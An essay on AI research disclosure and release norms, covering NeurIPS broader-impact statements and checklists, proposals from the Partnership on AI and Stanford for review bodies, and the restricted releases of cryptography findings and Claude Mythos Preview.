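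NeurIPS had already tried something close to the fifth recommendation. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the shortest statement was "Not applicable". About 10% of the papers effectively declined to discuss impacts, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The rate was 24% in optimization, the area that includes gradient descent, and 2% in applications, so authors drew roughly the same distinction that the Partnership later did. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on analyzing such issues.

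The statements leaned positive. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, although Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 statements in random order, sorted their contents by hand, and found that some authors listed only benefits.

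The Partnership had warned that authors might hide serious risks, but neither study can show whether authors hid risks or were unaware of them. An earlier experiment, described in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), suggests that ignorance matters a good deal. Nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to submit a register of risks. None addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

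Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. The great majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and more than 75% believed it had no influence on whether their paper was accepted. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think. The survey was small and open to anyone who saw it online, so it is a poor guide to how common either attitude was.

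The conference also had a version of the separate review. Papers that reviewers flagged went to a pool of ethics advisers if their technical reviews were strong. Prunkl and colleagues reported that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. A panel can manage 13 cases, but nobody checked the thousands of papers that reviewers did not flag, so it is unknown whether those were the right 13. The conference also blurred the distinction the Partnership wanted. Nanayakkara and colleagues pointed out that it promised not to reject a paper solely over its statement while reserving the right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

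### From statement to checklist

In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs dropped the separate statement and introduced a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. It asked whether they had discussed potential negative impacts on society. The Partnership, which published its white paper weeks later, welcomed the change. But Ashurst and colleagues noted a new cost. The 2020 statements had not counted toward the page limit, whereas any discussion of harms now competed for space with the rest of the paper. (The conference allowed an extra page, which authors could fill with anything.)

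The checklist is still in use. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) shows that by 2024 it asked about both positive and negative impacts. *FormCoach* (2025) and *Lost in the Request* (2026) reprint nearly identical instructions. NeurIPS rejects any paper that lacks the checklist without reviewing it. Authors answer each question with yes, no or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and the conference publishes them with the final paper.

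An author can therefore comply by answering no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "No" on broader impacts and explains that it mentions a benefit but does not address any harms. For a paper like that, the answer is honest and probably harmless. A face-swapping paper could give the same answer, and it would then be up to a reviewer to object.

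The best evidence on box-ticking comes from EMNLP, a language-processing conference that published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) extracted 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. Across all questions, about 45% of the explanations for answering "no" were blank or at most ten words long. Some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. Length is a rough test, since "we prove a theorem" may be explanation enough, and the study did not assess how dangerous the papers were. Still, a form that most authors can dismiss does little to make them reflect. The older format at NeurIPS looks better, since 90% wrote something in 2020, but the two conferences differ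 too much for a fair comparison.

### Reviewers, rivals and attackers

The Partnership on AI admitted that its recommendations would burden already overstretched reviewers, and proposed a database of experts to call on. The pressure has grown since then. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review or without it, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv explained that it had limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap in response to AI. Its moderators do not conduct peer review, so these numbers reflect reviewers' workload only indirectly. Preprints also create a more basic difficulty for the sixth recommendation, because a paper's full text may have been public for months by the time a conference panel considers redacting it.

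The Partnership also feared that authors would understate their contributions to avoid the longer discussion. This seems the least serious of its worries, because a paper with modest claims is unlikely to get into a good conference.

A published list of misuses could also guide attackers, a risk Ovadya and Whittlestone called an attention hazard. The Partnership suggested that authors submit the whole discussion for review and redact parts of it before publication. This would help protect the public, but it would also hide the most serious risks from outside experts who might have a remedy.

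### Risk levels and an advisory board

The white paper leaves two larger ideas for further work. One was to sort research into risk levels, as biologists do with their biosafety levels. These levels would grade the research itself, unlike Ovadya and Whittlestone's "release safety levels", which graded the people who would receive it. The factors that would raise a paper's level include making an activity vastly easier to scale, enabling the impersonation of humans, and making a significant advance in a contentious field. A strong face-swapping paper could meet all of these. The gradient descent paper would probably reach a higher level only if it amounted to a paradigm shift, which is another factor on the list. With levels, authors would know in advance what reviewers expected of them, but the Partnership acknowledged that the field had no consensus on what counts as risky.

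The other idea was an advisory board modeled on the NSABB. The US government created that board after the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership hoped that AI would not need a similar shock. It also acknowledged that the NSABB was an imperfect model, because it is an American body while AI research is global, and because the H5N1 affair had left its influence in doubt.

The Partnership had hoped to revise its recommendations and extend them to other groups, such as funders. In September 2026 the project's web page was still online but listed no work later than the white paper. The organization's newer publications are on other subjects, such as detecting failures in AI agents as they happen.

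### Weaknesses in cryptography

Conferences can review only what researchers submit. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages, and reported them to the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

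The companies wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Early internal review is the Partnership's recommendation that best fits this case, but outsiders can't judge how well the companies did it while the findings are restricted. The Partnership's usual remedy is fuller disclosure, which is dangerous here because a useful account of the risk would identify the weak systems. Finding those systems could be a large part of a skilled attacker's work.

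Coordinated disclosure suits cryptography much better than it suited synthetic media. Delaying publication gives standards bodies time to replace a weak algorithm and software makers time to distribute the replacement, though this can take years. But telling a government about a weakness doesn't guarantee that the people who would repair it find out. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may have a reason to leave a weakness alone. An independent board could advise without that conflict of interest, though one built like the NSABB would still answer to a single country.

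In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Lipton had said much the same about GPT-2, and two students soon proved him right, with little harm to anyone. A mistake about cryptography would do more harm. If a hostile government found the same weakness during a pause, it could exploit it while the people best placed to design a replacement had stopped work.

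## Stanford's proposal for a board to review access to models

The Partnership on AI left its idea of an advisory board for further work. A year later, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022) proposed a board with a narrower job, which was to advise developers on which outside researchers should get access to their models. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, wrote the post with Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich. A foundation model, such as GPT-3, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

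By then developers had adopted very different policies. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience, a research project led by Hugging Face, released their models broadly. OpenAI let the public use its models through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Microsoft offered an API only to selected academics. Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models.

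Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean research access, in which outside researchers get a model, its code or its data to study. They excluded products and trials with users from their proposal.

### Why developers should not decide alone

Liang and colleagues objected to each developer setting its policy independently, though they did not expect all developers to agree on a single policy. One developer can harm everybody by releasing something unsafe, and the danger grows with the number of developers even if all of them are fairly careful. Suppose ten companies have similar dangerous models, and each company has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that the models of 2022 might not justify much restriction, but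 they wanted caution because nobody knew what later models would be able to do.

The same uncertainty makes shared practice valuable. If one company discovers that its model leaks personal data and tells the others, they can learn of the risk before it harms their own users.

Commercial pressure discourages this kind of care. A company that spends three months on extra checks pays for them itself and may lose customers to a rival that skips them, while everyone benefits from the safer technology. Each company therefore tends to invest less in caution than companies would collectively want. Liang and colleagues thought collaboration and openness about decisions could help, and concluded that the field needed community norms for release.

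The argument makes a good case for norms, but it applies to more kinds of release than the proposed board would review. The board would review a professor's access to a model, but not the release of a product or a set of public weights, which is more likely to harm everyone.

### What, to whom, when and how

Ovadya and Whittlestone had sorted release options by content, timing and distribution. Liang and colleagues asked what to release, to whom, when and how. Their most useful addition was to divide what could be released into direct and indirect assets.

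Direct assets let someone use a model that already exists. Under the tightest arrangement, the developer runs a test on the researcher's behalf. This gives the developer close oversight but creates a bottleneck and rules out interactive work. An API gives the researcher more freedom, while the developer can still monitor users and cut them off. It is a form of structured access, Shevlane's term for letting people use a model under the developer's control. Access to the weights allows deeper research, such as inventing new methods of fine-tuning. The developer can still keep control if researchers work with the weights on its machines.

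Indirect assets, such as the training code, the training data, computing power and the paper describing the work, help someone build a model. A paper counts because a rich company or a government can use a sufficiently complete description to train its own copy, even if the developer withholds the weights. Liang and colleagues noted that, in practice, papers leave out too much for anyone to reproduce a model fully. The students who copied GPT-2 needed Grover's code as well as OpenAI's paper.

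Liang and colleagues described three groups that a developer could give access to, each wider than the last: colleagues the developer trusts, people who apply through a public call, and the general public. They considered the second group particularly important, presumably because a public call brings in more varied researchers than a developer's own contacts and allows more control than a public release.

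The Stanford researchers wanted access to widen in stages, each depending on conditions such as a passed safety test or enough time for analysis. They compared releasing a model to maintaining software, arguing that users should be able to report failures publicly and that developers should tell users when they change or withdraw a model.

### A proposal to study memorization

Language models sometimes memorize parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. Suppose a researcher at a small university wants to know how often a company's model gives out real people's phone numbers. Her proposal would go through the board's five steps like this:

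1. The company posts a call for proposals that names the model and lists privacy among the subjects it most wants people to study.
2. The researcher submits two or three pages. She has already run her test on a small public model and now wants to run it on the company's. She asks for API access, a computing budget and a copy of the training data, so that she can tell memorized numbers from made-up ones. She promises to publish only totals.
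3. The board's chairs assign at least three reviewers, including the company, to judge the proposal's scientific merit, importance and ethics plan. The company refuses to hand over its data. Another reviewer suggests that the company search the data for her and report only the matches, and she revises the proposal.
4. The chairs recommend approval, and the company makes the final decision to approve, reject or defer. It can go against the recommendation, but the wider community would know that it had.
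5. If the company approves, it gives her the access.

There was no rule about training data when she applied. After several similar cases, researchers might expect a developer that won't share its data to at least search it for them. Liang and colleagues meant norms to emerge this way, through decisions about a particular researcher, purpose, model and moment, because the risks of a concrete case are easier to weigh than those of openness in general. But other developers can learn from these cases only if they can read them. Liang and colleagues recommended transparency by default and let the board decide whether to make proposals, reviews and decisions public.

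Companies also have reasons to refuse access to researchers studying memorization. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that leading developers did not share training data, partly because of legal risk. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney were facing claims that they had used copyrighted work. Evidence that a model reproduces whole pages of a novel would greatly help the novelist's legal case.

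### A board that could only advise

A company that ignored the board would risk only its reputation. Liang and colleagues expected that discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind, and that a board without developers might lose touch with reality. They may have been right to settle for an advisory board, since few companies would voluntarily submit to one that could overrule them.

The limits on the board's scope are harder to defend. A company could follow the board's advice on every academic proposal and then sell the same model to millions of people without consulting it. The board would also have no influence over developers that publish their weights, because nobody would need to apply for access. Even a developer that plans to release a model gradually can lose control of its weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stability AI first offered its image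 generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. The board would mostly have dealt with companies that were already restricting access and persuaded some of them to open up a little. That would have been worth doing, but it would not have prevented the careless release that the argument begins with.

There is no evidence that anyone set up the board. Harrington and Vermeulen still described it as a proposal in August 2024. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, announced that the Stanford center had appointed a separate advisory board for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose.

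### Access without a board

In 2023 Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, found "no standards body or default convener" for discussions about safe release. She credited the Partnership on AI and the Stanford proposal with making space for these discussions, and called for a new third-party body to convene them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* placed models on a scale with six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, use on the developer's servers, an API, downloadable weights, and fully open, with the training data and every other component public. Large companies had moved toward the closed end since GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open.

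In *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor, Liang and colleagues examined the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk beyond what closed models or existing technologies already make possible. If scammers can already download a good voice cloner, a second one of the same quality adds little marginal risk, however much harm voice cloning does overall. The researchers found only limited evidence of marginal risk and urged policymakers to be cautious about regulating.

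This is a useful correction to arguments that count every possible misuse against a new model. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up, as they could with GPT-2's staged release. The 2022 post had guarded against this by asking developers to prepare for models that did not yet exist.

Companies continued to choose which researchers could access their models. Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers and found that companies could favor research that suited their priorities or threatened them less commercially. They recommended that an independent body select researchers, and they doubted that voluntary cooperation would suffice, since even the UK government's AI Safety Institute had struggled to get access to models before release. They based their proposal on a European Union rule that requires large online platforms to give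 researchers data. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Under such a rule, the company in the memorization example would have to justify its refusal, whereas the Stanford board would have left the choice to the company.

More recent work concerns outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reported that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. A European code of practice asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word, so Charnock and colleagues defined three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send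 the model requests and read its answers. At the middle level, they also get substantial information about the model and see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest level, they can examine everything inside the model and fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues suggested this level for models with a sudden leap in ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

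Anthropic announced such a leap on April 7, 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not plan to make the model generally available and instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

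On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Separate AI systems check for risky requests, and an older model answers those about cybersecurity and most of those about biology and chemistry. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

The four Stanford questions show how this differed from GPT-2's release:

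| Question | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What? | A paper, code and eventually all the weights | Use of the models on company-controlled servers, without the weights |
| To whom? | The public for smaller versions, and research partners for larger ones | Selected organizations, then customers in general |
| When? | Over nine months, with no schedule | After two months, once Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough |
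| How? | Reports on misuse and a detector for GPT-2 text | Filters on requests, and 30 days' storage of all traffic to help detect misuse |

GPT-2's early partners studied the model, while the Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Stanford board's remit would not have covered Glasswing, because it was deployment to defenders rather than research access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program". Anthropic also withheld most indirect assets, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the architecture, training data and training methods of the June models as undisclosed.

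The case for delay was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2, because defenders could use the time to repair specific flaws. By the time of the announcement, maintainers had repaired a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting one model no longer mattered because of progress in models that anyone can download. Lipton had made a similar objection about GPT-2, but the objection is weaker here because repairing a flaw also protects against attackers who use other models.

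Anthropic did not keep the final decision for long. On June 12, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company disabled both June models for everyone to comply. The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on July 1.

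### Could outsiders check the danger?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK institute now called the AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones and reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

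It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

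By May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in cybersecurity thought the reaction was overblown. Most people had no access to the model, so they could not settle the matter by trying it. Some skeptics pointed to results that showed it performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that several of those results came from an earlier, weaker version than the one the partners were using.

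Anthropic provided some evidence that others could check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD repair in the public code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were about 27 years old. He wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to get attention, but he thought the caution was justified this time. For many flaws that still needed repair, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, people can use the hashes to confirm what the company knew in April, but until then they can't tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious.

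So the evidence was good enough to justify a short delay, though much of it came from Anthropic or from organizations it had chosen. Even an outside evaluator with deep access may be unable to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The US government also tests models, but under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to Tech Policy Press.

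In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best choice to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. In October it expanded its own access program into three tiers, and security teams apply to Anthropic to join them.
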